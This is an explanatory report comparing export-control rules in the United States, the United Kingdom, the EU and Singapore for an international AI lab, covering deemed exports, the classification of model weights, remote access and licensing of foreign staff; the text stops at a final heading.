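# Export controls on staff, models and chips at an international AI lab: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore compared

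## What counts as an export when nothing is shipped

Export controls are laws that require a person or company to get a government's permission before transferring certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people. Most trade needs no permission. The controls cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian items that also have military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and the chips that run AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department runs separate rules for weapons.

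An AI lab rarely ships anything, but it can still export. An engineer who emails a chip design abroad has exported it, and under US law a lab can make an export even when everyone involved is in the same room.

### Why states control know-how

The basic case for controlling knowledge along with goods is that blocking the sale of a machine achieves little if the buyer can get the drawings and build one. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) cites national security and foreign policy, including human rights, as grounds for controlling goods, software, technology and services alike. The foreign policy reasons BIS lists include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, regional stability and terrorism.

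"Technology" here is narrowly defined as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It includes the process recipe for an advanced chip but not a sales forecast for the same chip, so the EAR do not apply to the forecast. The EAR also exclude information that anyone may freely read and pass on, so a published paper raises far fewer problems than a company's internal notes.

### The four questions

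BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts an exporter starts from: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and any other conduct, such as financing a weapons project. British, EU and Singaporean officials consider much the same first four, but use their own control lists.

Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the item and the reasons for controlling it. For example, advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and 3E001 covers technology, including the technology for those chips. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and seldom needs a licence. Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS to do it. An exporter who misclassifies an item in good faith still needs any licence that the correct classification requires.

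To answer the second question, the exporter usually looks up the reasons for control on a chart that lists countries. An X against the destination means that the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. Many rules also refer to groups of countries, and the one that matters most to an AI lab is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists them, including China and Russia, but the State Department's own list prevails if the two differ. Membership changes, so a copy of the list in a lab's staff handbook will eventually be out of date. For example, BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from the group in February 2026, after the White House announced the end of the arms embargo in October 2025.

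Answering the third question partly involves checking names against the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS often refuses these licences.

The fourth question leads to end-use controls, which are licence requirements that depend on what the recipient will do with an item. These can apply even to items that are on no control list. A lab could send an ordinary laptop to a client in most countries without a licence, but would need one if it knew the client wanted the laptop for a nuclear weapons programme. For BIS, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS infers such awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

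The newest end-use control covers AI chips, which are listed items. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to certain data centres anywhere in the world. It applies when the sender knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule targets Chinese companies that train their models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

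If the answers indicate that a licence is needed, the exporter can apply to BIS for one or use a licence exception, which is a permission already written into the regulations for transactions that meet stated conditions. Exceptions are quicker, but under BIS's *License Exceptions*, the agency may suspend or revoke any of them without notice. A research programme that depends on one could therefore suddenly lose its legal basis.

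### Release, and the five kinds of movement

The central idea for a laboratory is "release", the act by which a person learns controlled information. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either in speech or writing. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments.

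An inspection counts as an export only if it reveals controlled technology or source code. A visitor may learn something controlled by reading an AI chip's design notes over an engineer's shoulder, but not by walking past a rack of the chips. American research institutions apply roughly this distinction to their own staff. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* tells researchers that a foreign person in the United States may operate equipment controlled under the EAR without an export licence, but that disclosing the technology or source code behind it may need one. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, counts hands-on training as a release if it involves controlled "use" technology, so showing a new colleague which buttons to press can become a release if it leads to explaining how the machine works.

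Anyone who shares login details, knowing that this will release controlled technology without permission, needs the same authorisation as they would to share the technology itself.

The remaining definitions, in sections 734.13 to 734.16 of the EAR, describe where an item or knowledge goes. In the examples, the design files are controlled technology of US origin, and the Indian colleague is a citizen of India with no permanent residence elsewhere.

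| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending, taking or transmitting an item out of the United States | An engineer in San Francisco emails the design files to the London office |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The engineer explains the files to an Indian colleague in San Francisco |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The London office ships a US-made server to Singapore |
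| Deemed reexport | Releasing technology or source code that is subject to the EAR, outside the United States, to a person from a third country | A British engineer in London explains the files to an Indian colleague there |
| Transfer (in-country) | A change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country | The Singapore office gives the server to a start-up downstairs |

An event that counts as an export does not necessarily need a licence. The Indian colleague's lesson in San Francisco is an export to India, so the lab must check whether sending the same files there would need a licence. Often it would not. The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which is harder to determine for someone with several citizenships or residencies.

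The two "deemed" rules cover source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. A foreign colleague in San Francisco may therefore use a compiled program without causing a deemed export, even when reading its source code would count as one.

Sharing controlled technology outside the United States is a deemed reexport only if the recipient is a national of a third country. If a London office has lawfully received the design files, a British engineer there can read them without any further export, because the files are already in Britain and the engineer is British. Sharing them with an Indian colleague in the same office is a deemed reexport to India. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives a similar example, in which a firm in country A employs someone from country B. Before sharing the technology with that employee, the firm must obtain any licence it would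 need to transfer it to country B. The regulations exempt many such releases to regular employees, on conditions that vary with the employee's nationality and the employer's safeguards.

In-country transfer is the easiest to miss, because a server's end use can change while it stays in its rack. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that starts providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers can need a licence for chips it obtained for another purpose.

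Encryption takes much routine traffic out of the rules. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard protects it, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. A lab can therefore send encrypted controlled files between its offices in different countries, but a release occurs once a foreign colleague decrypts and reads them.

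### Who is in the room, or what crosses the border

The United States differs from the other three jurisdictions mainly in its deemed export rule, which makes controls depend on the nationality of the person who receives the knowledge, as well as on whether the technology crosses the border. British, EU and Singaporean controls mostly depend on whether the technology leaves the territory.

If a colleague in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese citizen who works at the lab on an ordinary work visa, that counts as an export to China, and the lab needs whatever permission it would need to send the designs to Shanghai. In London, Paris or Singapore, the host country's law would ordinarily not treat this as an export if the designs were developed entirely locally and use no American technology, because they have not been sent abroad. If the Chinese employee then takes the designs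 to Shanghai on a laptop, she has exported them under all four systems.

Travellers are not exempt from export controls because of their nationality, either. A British researcher who takes controlled designs from London to Tokyo has exported them from Britain, even if no Japanese colleague ever sees them.

Under the American rule, a lab must check whether giving a new hire access to each controlled item they might see would count as an export. It may have to check again when someone is promoted or changes teams. Under a territorial rule, the lab mostly has to monitor what goes abroad through emails, shared drives, business trips and remote logins by staff. This still takes effort, but the lab doesn't have to classify staff by nationality.

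The contrast has exceptions on both sides. British and EU law can apply to some technical help given at home, depending on its purpose or recipient. Under US law, a person's foreign citizenship no longer matters once they have permanent residence in the United States. US law also defines export separately for encryption source code. That definition covers sending the code abroad or transferring it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate, but does not mention sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same office.

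More seriously, a lab does not escape US controls by choosing a country with territorial export rules, because items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. If the designs in the London example had come from California, showing them to the Chinese researcher would be a deemed reexport to China under US law, regardless of British law. BIS states explicitly that complying with a foreign country's rules does not excuse anyone from complying with the EAR, or vice versa.

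### The problem for an international lab

A lab that recruits worldwide and is choosing between the United States, the United Kingdom, an EU country and Singapore will face export controls on its staff, models and chips.

The lab's staff will hold many passports, some from D:5 countries. Its researchers will probably want to work with closed models from American companies, which customers can use without receiving the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That access can disappear quickly. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two new models from the American company Anthropic in June 2026. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

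The chips will almost certainly be American designs, and US rules apply to many advanced chips even when a factory elsewhere makes them. Morrison Foerster reports that advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. Transactions with qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are excluded, subject to reporting, so two labs in Singapore could face different rules for the same chip.

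The lab first has to know which of the things its staff handle are controlled. The control list is of limited help for AI models, because the same November rule removed ECCN 4E091, the entry BIS created for model weights in January 2025.

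## Deciding whether a model, its weights or its code is controlled

For export purposes, an AI model is a set of separate items: the architecture (the design of its calculations), the code that trains and runs it, the weights, and the related papers, internal notes and test results. If a lab publishes the paper and the code that runs the model but keeps the weights private, US law treats the weights differently from the published paper and code. The lab therefore has to classify each item separately.

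The lab first asks whether the EAR apply to the item, and checks the control list only if they do. Published material and the results of fundamental research fall outside the EAR. Other technology and software under US jurisdiction are subject to the EAR, so the lab looks for a list entry that describes the item. If no entry does, the item is EAR99.

Under part 734 of the EAR, a classification or advisory opinion from BIS does not count as a decision that an item is subject to the regulations. Other agencies, not BIS, have sole charge of some work. The Energy Department, for example, handles technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium.

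### When weights count as published

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS's examples include public libraries, open conferences, websites that anyone can visit and subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy, so technology or software can count as published even if people have to pay for it.

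Weights that anyone may download and pass on meet this test. Weights behind a paid service do not, even if anyone can subscribe, because subscribers receive only the model's answers. Weights given only to vetted researchers who promise not to share them also fail. Some developers let anyone copy their weights but forbid certain uses. These weights probably pass, because the test concerns dissemination rather than use, but BIS has not addressed the point in section 734.7.

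The exclusion can apply before publication. A lab may send a manuscript, a dataset or an algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided it intends the material to become public if accepted. The provision's catch-all, "some other representation of knowledge", could plausibly include weights awaiting release.

Encryption source code in electronic form is an exception because it can remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online, although the same code printed in a book does not. Few AI labs write their own cryptography, but those that do should check that code separately.

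### When research counts as fundamental

BIS defines fundamental research in section 734.8 as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that comes out of this research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Both company and university research can qualify.

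Weights that a lab keeps secret do not qualify for the exclusion because the lab does not intend to publish them. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the EAR. The lab can still publish a paper about the model, but the exclusion will cover only the paper.

A lab may also train a model it intends to release, then withhold the weights because safety test results alarm its managers. The weights are subject to the EAR from then on, and the lab has to consider foreign colleagues who already have copies.

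Restrictions on publication can defeat the exclusion, but section 734.8 allows two kinds of review that a private lab might meet. One is a check that publication will not compromise patent rights, if it causes only a temporary delay. The other is a sponsor's check that a paper does not accidentally disclose the sponsor's own confidential information. An American AI company that sponsors a study of its model can therefore ask to see the draft to protect its trade secrets. If the contract also lets the company block findings that embarrass it, the researchers are no longer free to publish and the exclusion does not apply.

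Many of the methods a safety lab studies, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards, could help an attacker, so the lab might let an internal committee stop a paper. That review is neither a patent check nor a sponsor's check. The most natural reading is that results the committee withholds become subject to the EAR, while results it clears for publication are excluded, since BIS restores the exclusion once all restrictions have expired or the parties have removed them. Under a separate provision, research that a lab voluntarily submits to the US government for review counts as intended for publication when the lab releases it in line with that review.

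If the US government funds a project on condition that foreign nationals are excluded, the results qualify as fundamental research only after the lab has satisfied that condition and is free to publish. A clause that only restates the lab's duties under export control law does not count as such a condition.

Section 734.8 covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a US company lends a lab the closed weights of its model for a study that the lab will publish in full, the findings are excluded from the EAR, but the weights remain subject to it. This distinction is important for outside safety research on closed models, which usually publishes its results.

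### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

Most leading labs keep their best weights secret, so neither exclusion applies to those weights and the labs have to check the control list. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the list to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included operations used in later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) but not those used to collect the data.

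BIS singled out weights mainly because they can be copied and sent anywhere at once, so a single theft may be irreversible, and because someone who holds them can more easily remove a developer's safeguards. It based the threshold on the number of training operations because that number roughly tracks a model's abilities and developers plan it before training begins. BIS accepted that better measures might appear.

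The entry required a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for a list of 18 allied countries and territories and presume denial for everywhere else. The list included the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members, but not Singapore. A licence exception let organisations headquartered in the listed places receive weights without applying for a licence, if security conditions were met. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the training ran on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR.

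For a lab with staff of many nationalities, the most important part was an exclusion for employees. The new licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to an organisation's employees if the organisation or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. Under this entry, a lab headquartered in London could have given the weights to a Chinese employee without a licence, but a Singaporean lab could not.

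BIS exempted open-weight models, using the same definition of "published" as section 734.7. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of no open model above the threshold. It also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal weights if they could download equally good ones. The minimum capability at which closed models were controlled would therefore have risen as open models improved.

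A developer who fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private was also exempt if the extra training used no more than 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The fixed figure applied until matching the best open model took more than 8×10^25 operations.

None of this ever had practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in that period which parts still applied, particularly those that restated older guidance. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally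 ended the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirms that BIS never enforced it. An executive order changed the term "AI" used in earlier rules, so anyone searching the new text will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead.

### What class closed weights fall into now

An item remains subject to the EAR after its entry is removed from the control list. Closed weights of US origin are still unpublished, and if no other entry describes them, they are EAR99, however much computing power was used to train them. The companion rule for weights trained abroad applied only to items in ECCN 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

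Other entries may cover a model, but only in narrow cases. In December 2024 BIS added controls on software that can be used to design advanced AI chips, and a lab that builds a model specifically for chip design should check whether those controls cover it. They are much less likely to cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at electronics.

Even if its weights are EAR99, a lab cannot send them to an organisation on the Entity List without whatever licence that listing requires. It must also check US embargoes, including those that the Treasury Department runs separately from BIS. Under end-use controls, a lab needs a licence if it knows that a customer wants the weights for designing missiles or for chemical or biological weapons. American citizens also have a personal duty, because the EAR restrict their support for such programmes, and for certain military-intelligence users,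 wherever they work. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control on data centres covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology, so it matters more for where a lab trains and runs its models than for who holds the weights.

EAR99 status could also end quickly. BIS can control an item under a temporary series of ECCNs while it decides on a permanent classification. The US government can also restrict one company's models without changing the control list, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. A lab that gives every employee a copy of its weights because they are EAR99 today will find it hard to get those copies back if that status changes.

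### Whether weights are technology, source code or object code

The deemed export rules exclude object code. If weights are object code, a lab in San Francisco can share them with any colleague in the building without an export taking place, but not if they are technology or source code. The distinction affects only sharing within a country, because emailing the weights to London is an export in all three cases. It seldom decides whether the lab needs a licence while weights are EAR99, but it would matter a great deal if BIS listed them again.

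The argument for treating weights as object code is intuitive. A weights file is an enormous table of numbers that a machine loads and runs but nobody can read. People who run a compiled program learn what it does but not how to build it, which is presumably why the rules leave object code out. The same is largely true of people who run a model. BIS also described AI models as "software programs" in the 2025 rule.

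The definition fits weights badly, though. Under the EAR, object code is what results when a programming system converts source code into a form that a machine can execute. A training algorithm produces weights by adjusting numbers step by step rather than by converting source code, and the finished numbers contain no instructions. The program that uses them to run the model is separate and often public.

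The one argument for treating weights as source code is that developers change a model by adjusting its weights, much as programmers change a program by editing its source code. But source code expresses a process in a form that a person can write and a system can translate, while weights are a table of learned numbers that is neither written nor translated.

The remaining category is technology. If the item is the working model, the weights are information needed to use it. BIS made a similar point in 2025, when it wrote that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs. The objection is that weights seem more like part of the model than information about it, and that a person learns very little from having them.

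BIS's practice nevertheless suggests that weights are technology rather than software. The letter E in an ECCN marks technology and D marks software, so 4E091 was a technology entry, and BIS discussed it under technology controls. The exclusion for employees is stronger evidence. It lifted a licence requirement for deemed exports, which would have been unnecessary if weights were object code, because releasing object code is not a deemed export.

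Weights might also be plain data, neither technology nor software. Information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. A lab would be unwise to rely on this, because BIS asserted authority over weights in 2025 and did not give it up when it withdrew one list entry. It is safer to treat closed weights as technology. If that is wrong, the lab has carried out some unnecessary checks, whereas a lab that wrongly treats them as object code may have made exports that it never checked.

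### What BIS has written about remote use

Most people who use a closed model never hold its weights. The relevant guidance for them is three advisory opinions, letters in which BIS answered companies' questions about cloud computing. All three predate modern chatbots, but BIS still had them posted in its *Advisory Opinions* list in May 2026.

BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. If the provider also sends software that is subject to the EAR, that is an export. Unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting that teach a customer how to use the service can count as technology. The user, not the provider, is responsible for data that the user takes away.

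BIS added that a provider of such a service need not ask customers their nationality. However, the restrictions on Americans' support for missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes apply to services even when the EAR otherwise do not, so a provider who knows that a customer is working on missiles has to consider where the customer is. If a computer was supplied under a licence that bars certain nationals from logging in, that condition still applies when the owner rents the machine out, although BIS made an exception for pooled systems where nobody can tell which machine a user has reached.

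According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a US law firm, the January 2011 opinion means that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT administrators on its staff who might see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), pointed out that the first two opinions cover a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the user of the service, which would be the lab if it stored its weights on rented servers.

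The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to how people use AI models. It concerned an online store whose customers used applications on a server without downloading them. BIS concluded that no software is exported, since the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign government users could therefore run certain encryption software on a US server without a licence, even where a copy would have required one. BIS cautioned, however, that there "may be export of technology in this context".

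Lawyers disagreed about how reassuring this was. DeButts (2014) thought the third opinion completed the explanation of how companies can lawfully offer cloud services abroad without export licences. The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that providers could still trigger the rules unwittingly. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* found BIS's view literalist. A foreigner can use Photoshop on an American server just as if it were on a local hard drive, apart from a slight lag, but only a downloaded copy counts as an export.

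That objection is even stronger for AI models, because remote access to a powerful model gives a user most of its capabilities. The law has so far kept the literal view. The 2025 rule restricted weights but placed no new limits on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November 2026 rule narrows BIS's position on remote access without overturning it. Under that position, people abroad may use software on a US server as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

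The letters may not cover an AI lab. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations, and the company that wrote to BIS had explained that it could not see what its customers were running. A lab that offers its own model knows what its customers are running, and the model generates the answers. The caveat about technology in the 2014 letter therefore matters more for a lab than it did for an online shop.

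### Five kinds of access

Chatting with a model on the lab's server is the easiest case. Under the 2014 opinion, no software is exported, so the lab only has to check the text that comes back. A model that has learned only from published material will mostly repeat published information, which is outside the EAR. The risk comes from material the lab has added. If the lab fine-tuned the model on a chip company's unpublished process notes, or connected it to a folder that contains them, an answer that discloses those notes to a foreign colleague is a release, just as it would be if an engineer read them aloud. The lab can manage this risk by controlling which documents the model can access, without restricting who may chat with it.

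Calling the model through an API puts the user in the same legal position, since the weights stay on the server. Public client libraries raise no problem, but unpublished tools or an engineer's detailed advice on using the system, if provided with API access, may themselves be software or technology, usually EAR99. An API key is probably not the kind of licence key that lawyers warn about, because it gives access to a hosted service and does not unlock a copy of the software. Some services let users fine-tune a model through an API, which changes the weights but does not transfer them to the user.

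Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, often need a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. None of the three opinions deals with activations. By the logic of the 2014 letter, the software has not moved, but the researcher receives far more than an ordinary user does, and enough activations can reveal the weights. In its simplest form, a layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a grid of weights W to give outputs y = Wx. If x has d numbers, a researcher who records d independent inputs and their outputs can solve for W, apart from rounding errors. A few thousand words of text might be enough for one layer of a large model. Unlimited recording of activations is therefore close to downloading the weights, and a lab should give both the same protection. It can let researchers run their analyses on the server and take away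 only graphs and summary figures.

The opinions on remote use do not cover downloading the weights. If the lab sends a copy from San Francisco to London, it has exported it. If the copy goes to a foreign colleague's workstation in San Francisco, the lab has made a deemed export, assuming that weights are technology. Neither will often need a licence while the weights are EAR99, but the checks on recipients and end uses still apply. A visiting researcher whose home university is on the Entity List deserves a closer look than a permanent employee from the same country. The lab also loses control of a downloaded copy, and a later change in the law will not restore that control.

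Editing the training code is the clearest case in law, because the code is clearly source code. A foreign colleague who reads it on a screen has already received it, so read-only access and a ban on downloads do not prevent a release, as they might with a hosted model. Unpublished training code is subject to the EAR but will normally be classified as EAR99. The parts to check are encryption functions, tools for designing advanced chips, and low-level routines that engineers wrote using a chipmaker's unpublished design notes. A lab can move those parts into a separate repository with its own access list instead of restricting the whole codebase.

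## Working out which foreign nationals need a licence at a US site

Once a lab has classified its code, weights and documents, it can work out who in a US office may see them. The deemed export rules make this partly a question of nationality, though far fewer people need a licence than the general principle suggests. For each employee, the lab has five things to check:

1. Is the employee a foreign person?
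2. If so, which country counts as theirs?
3. Which technology or source code will the job reveal to them?
4. Would sending it to that country need a licence, and does an exemption or licence exception remove the need?
5. Is the employee, or any other organisation they work for, on a US list of restricted parties?

It often makes sense to start with the third check, because nationality will rarely matter if a job involves only published material and EAR99 items. The fifth check applies to everyone, including US citizens.

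### Who is a foreign person

Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, students, visiting scholars and people on work visas are all foreign persons, however long they have lived in the United States. Permanent residents (green card holders) are not, even if they received the card last week.

The government must have granted the status. An employee with a pending green card application is still a foreign person, and applicants from India and China often wait many years. Refugees and people granted asylum are protected, but someone waiting for a decision on an asylum claim generally is not.

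### Which country counts

If an employee has ties to two foreign countries, BIS's general policy is to base the licence requirement on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Place of birth and the passport used to enter the United States do not determine the requirement.

| Employee in San Francisco | Country that counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
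| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | No other citizenship or permanent residence |
| Iranian citizen who also became German in 2021 | Germany | German citizenship came later |
| Russian citizen with permanent residence in Britain since 2023 | United Kingdom | Permanent residence came later |
| Chinese citizen who spent six years in London on work visas | China | A work visa is not permanent residence |
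| British citizen who became a permanent resident of Hong Kong in 2022 | China | Permanent residence came later, and Hong Kong counts as China |
| Iranian citizen with a green card | None | Not a foreign person |

Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a British citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Hong Kong can count as Chinese. If the same person had become British after becoming a Hong Kong permanent resident, the relevant country would be the United Kingdom. Personnel files therefore need to record the dates of citizenship and permanent residence, not only nationalities.

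Some cases are unclear, such as a Chinese citizen whose Canadian permanent residence has lapsed. The lab can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. BIS also invites labs to ask when there are signs that someone is involved in prohibited activities, such as a missile programme. In those cases, a recent second passport may not settle which nationality counts.

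The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter, because they count every citizenship a person has ever held and any current permanent residence. The Iranian-German engineer in the table would count as German for a civilian chip design, but as both Iranian and German for missile guidance software.

### The exemption for advanced chip technology

BIS introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 to restrict exports that would help China modernise its military and conduct surveillance (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The controls also cover the technology behind the chips, so under the ordinary deemed export rule a lab would need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a controlled design.

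A lab has generally not needed a licence for foreign nationals at a US site to access technology covered by the AI chip controls, because section 742.6(a)(6)(iv) of the EAR exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports from those controls. The exemption appears in the June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Regional stability is one of the reasons for control that BIS uses in its country chart and the main legal basis for the AI chip rules.

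The exemption covered technology and software for the chips and for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds them data. It also covered technology for much of the equipment that makes advanced chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* that, as a result, Chinese nationals in the United States would not need BIS licences to see technology or source code related to the controlled items.

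The June text also contained the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips and their technology. Without the exemption, the requirement would formally have applied to a British or Japanese engineer in San Francisco as well as a Chinese one.

The November 2026 rule changed the paragraphs around the exemption when it removed that worldwide requirement and added the one for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions deemed exports. BIS would probably have announced the end of an exemption that American chip companies rely on to employ foreign engineers, so the exemption more likely than not survives. A lab should still check the current text of section 742.6(a)(6)(iv) before showing anyone controlled chip designs.

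A mistake about this exemption could affect many employees. Morrison Foerster report that the restored and new country requirements cover chips and related software and technology. If BIS had removed the exemption, a lab might need licences for Singaporean and Brazilian chip engineers in California as well as Chinese ones.

Even if the exemption remains in place, it removes only the regional stability requirements in paragraph (a)(6), so the same file may still be controlled for another reason. The exemption also does not cover sending or taking anything abroad.

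### What can still require a licence

In September 2024 BIS added controls on several newer technologies, with narrower exemptions for foreign staff. Two of them could matter to an AI lab with a hardware team: technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, and technology for quantum computers and related equipment. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel, a design chipmakers use in their most advanced manufacturing processes.

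Under section 742.6(a)(10), the licence requirement for both is worldwide, but it applies to deemed exports only when the foreign national's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5. D:1 lists countries that BIS treats as national security concerns, and it overlaps with D:5, which lists arms-embargoed countries. A German or Indian engineer could read gate-all-around process notes in San Francisco without a licence, but a Chinese or Russian colleague might need one.

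BIS also included a "grandfather clause", which exempts from the new requirement employees and contractors who were already working for an affected organisation on 6 September 2024, whether or not their jobs were permanent. The exemption also covers future versions of the same technology. Its purpose is to avoid disrupting research already under way, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. People on a restricted-party list are not exempt, however long they have worked there.

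The clause treats the two technologies differently:

- A Chinese quantum engineer who was at the company on that date can continue without a licence under the clause.
- A Chinese engineer working on gate-all-around chips cannot use the clause, even after ten years in the same job, but may be able to rely on a general licence.

A general licence is a standing permission that needs no individual application. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say that the one BIS added in 2024 covers deemed exports of certain technology and software, subject to annual reports. Its terms are in General Order No. 6, in part 736 of the EAR, and are worth reading before a lab applies for an individual licence for a Chinese or Russian specialist. BIS had not yet settled its approach to quantum researchers, and in the rule it invited comments on a different licensing policy or procedure for them (BIS, 2024).

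The grandfather clause refers to people "already employed by entities subject to this control", but does not specify whether the protection still applies when an engineer changes employer. A lab that recruits a Chinese quantum specialist from another American company in 2026 should not assume that it does.

These technologies are also subject to a parallel licence requirement for national security reasons, in section 742.4(a)(5), so a lab that finds an exclusion in section 742.6 must check that section 742.4 has a matching one. The same caution applies to older entries on the control list. Two are especially relevant to computing:

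- **High-performance computers.** ECCN 4E001 covers technology for certain computers and their software. National security controls can apply to it separately from the AI chip rules, for instance if a lab designs its own supercomputer.
- **Encryption.** ECCN 5E002 covers technology for encryption products, which include some servers and networking equipment. A licence exception called ENC lets US companies share much of this with their foreign employees for internal work, but not with nationals of a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran.

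Many entries also carry anti-terrorism controls, which affect only a few countries. An Iranian citizen without another country's citizenship or permanent residence may therefore need a licence for technology that a Chinese colleague can see without one.

Most staff at an AI lab will never encounter deemed export licensing. For example, if a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a team that trains language models, the lab ordinarily doesn't need a licence to share the training code and closed weights with them, because both are probably EAR99. If the same employee moves to a team designing a chip for a factory's gate-all-around process, the lab has to check whether it needs a licence for the new job before sharing any documents.

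### Why running a GPU cluster is usually not a release

A lab's most valuable controlled goods are often its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run models. Foreign staff can nearly always work with them without a licence, because using a chip does not usually teach anyone how to design or build it.

The EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads these six elements together, so information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six, unless a control list entry names individual elements. Instructions for operating a cluster do not meet the definition, even combined with instructions for installing it and replacing failed parts, because they leave out overhaul and refurbishing.

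ECCN 3E001, the entry for AI chip technology, is narrower still because it covers technology for developing or producing the chips, but not for using them. A Chinese engineer can therefore schedule training runs, install drivers, diagnose faults and replace a broken GPU without receiving anything that 3E001 controls.

The position changes if the work requires unpublished design information. A chipmaker might give a large customer circuit diagrams under a confidentiality agreement, or the source code of the firmware that controls a chip's basic functions. The lab should ask the supplier how that material is classified before a foreign engineer opens it. Some entries for military equipment list the elements of "use" separately, so a repair manual alone can be controlled under those entries.

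BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing power does not usually affect staff either. It depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and having a Chinese citizen run jobs for an American lab does not change that. The rule may apply if a visiting researcher uses the cluster on behalf of an employer in Beijing, because the computing power may then be going to that employer.

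### The employer test and the Entity List

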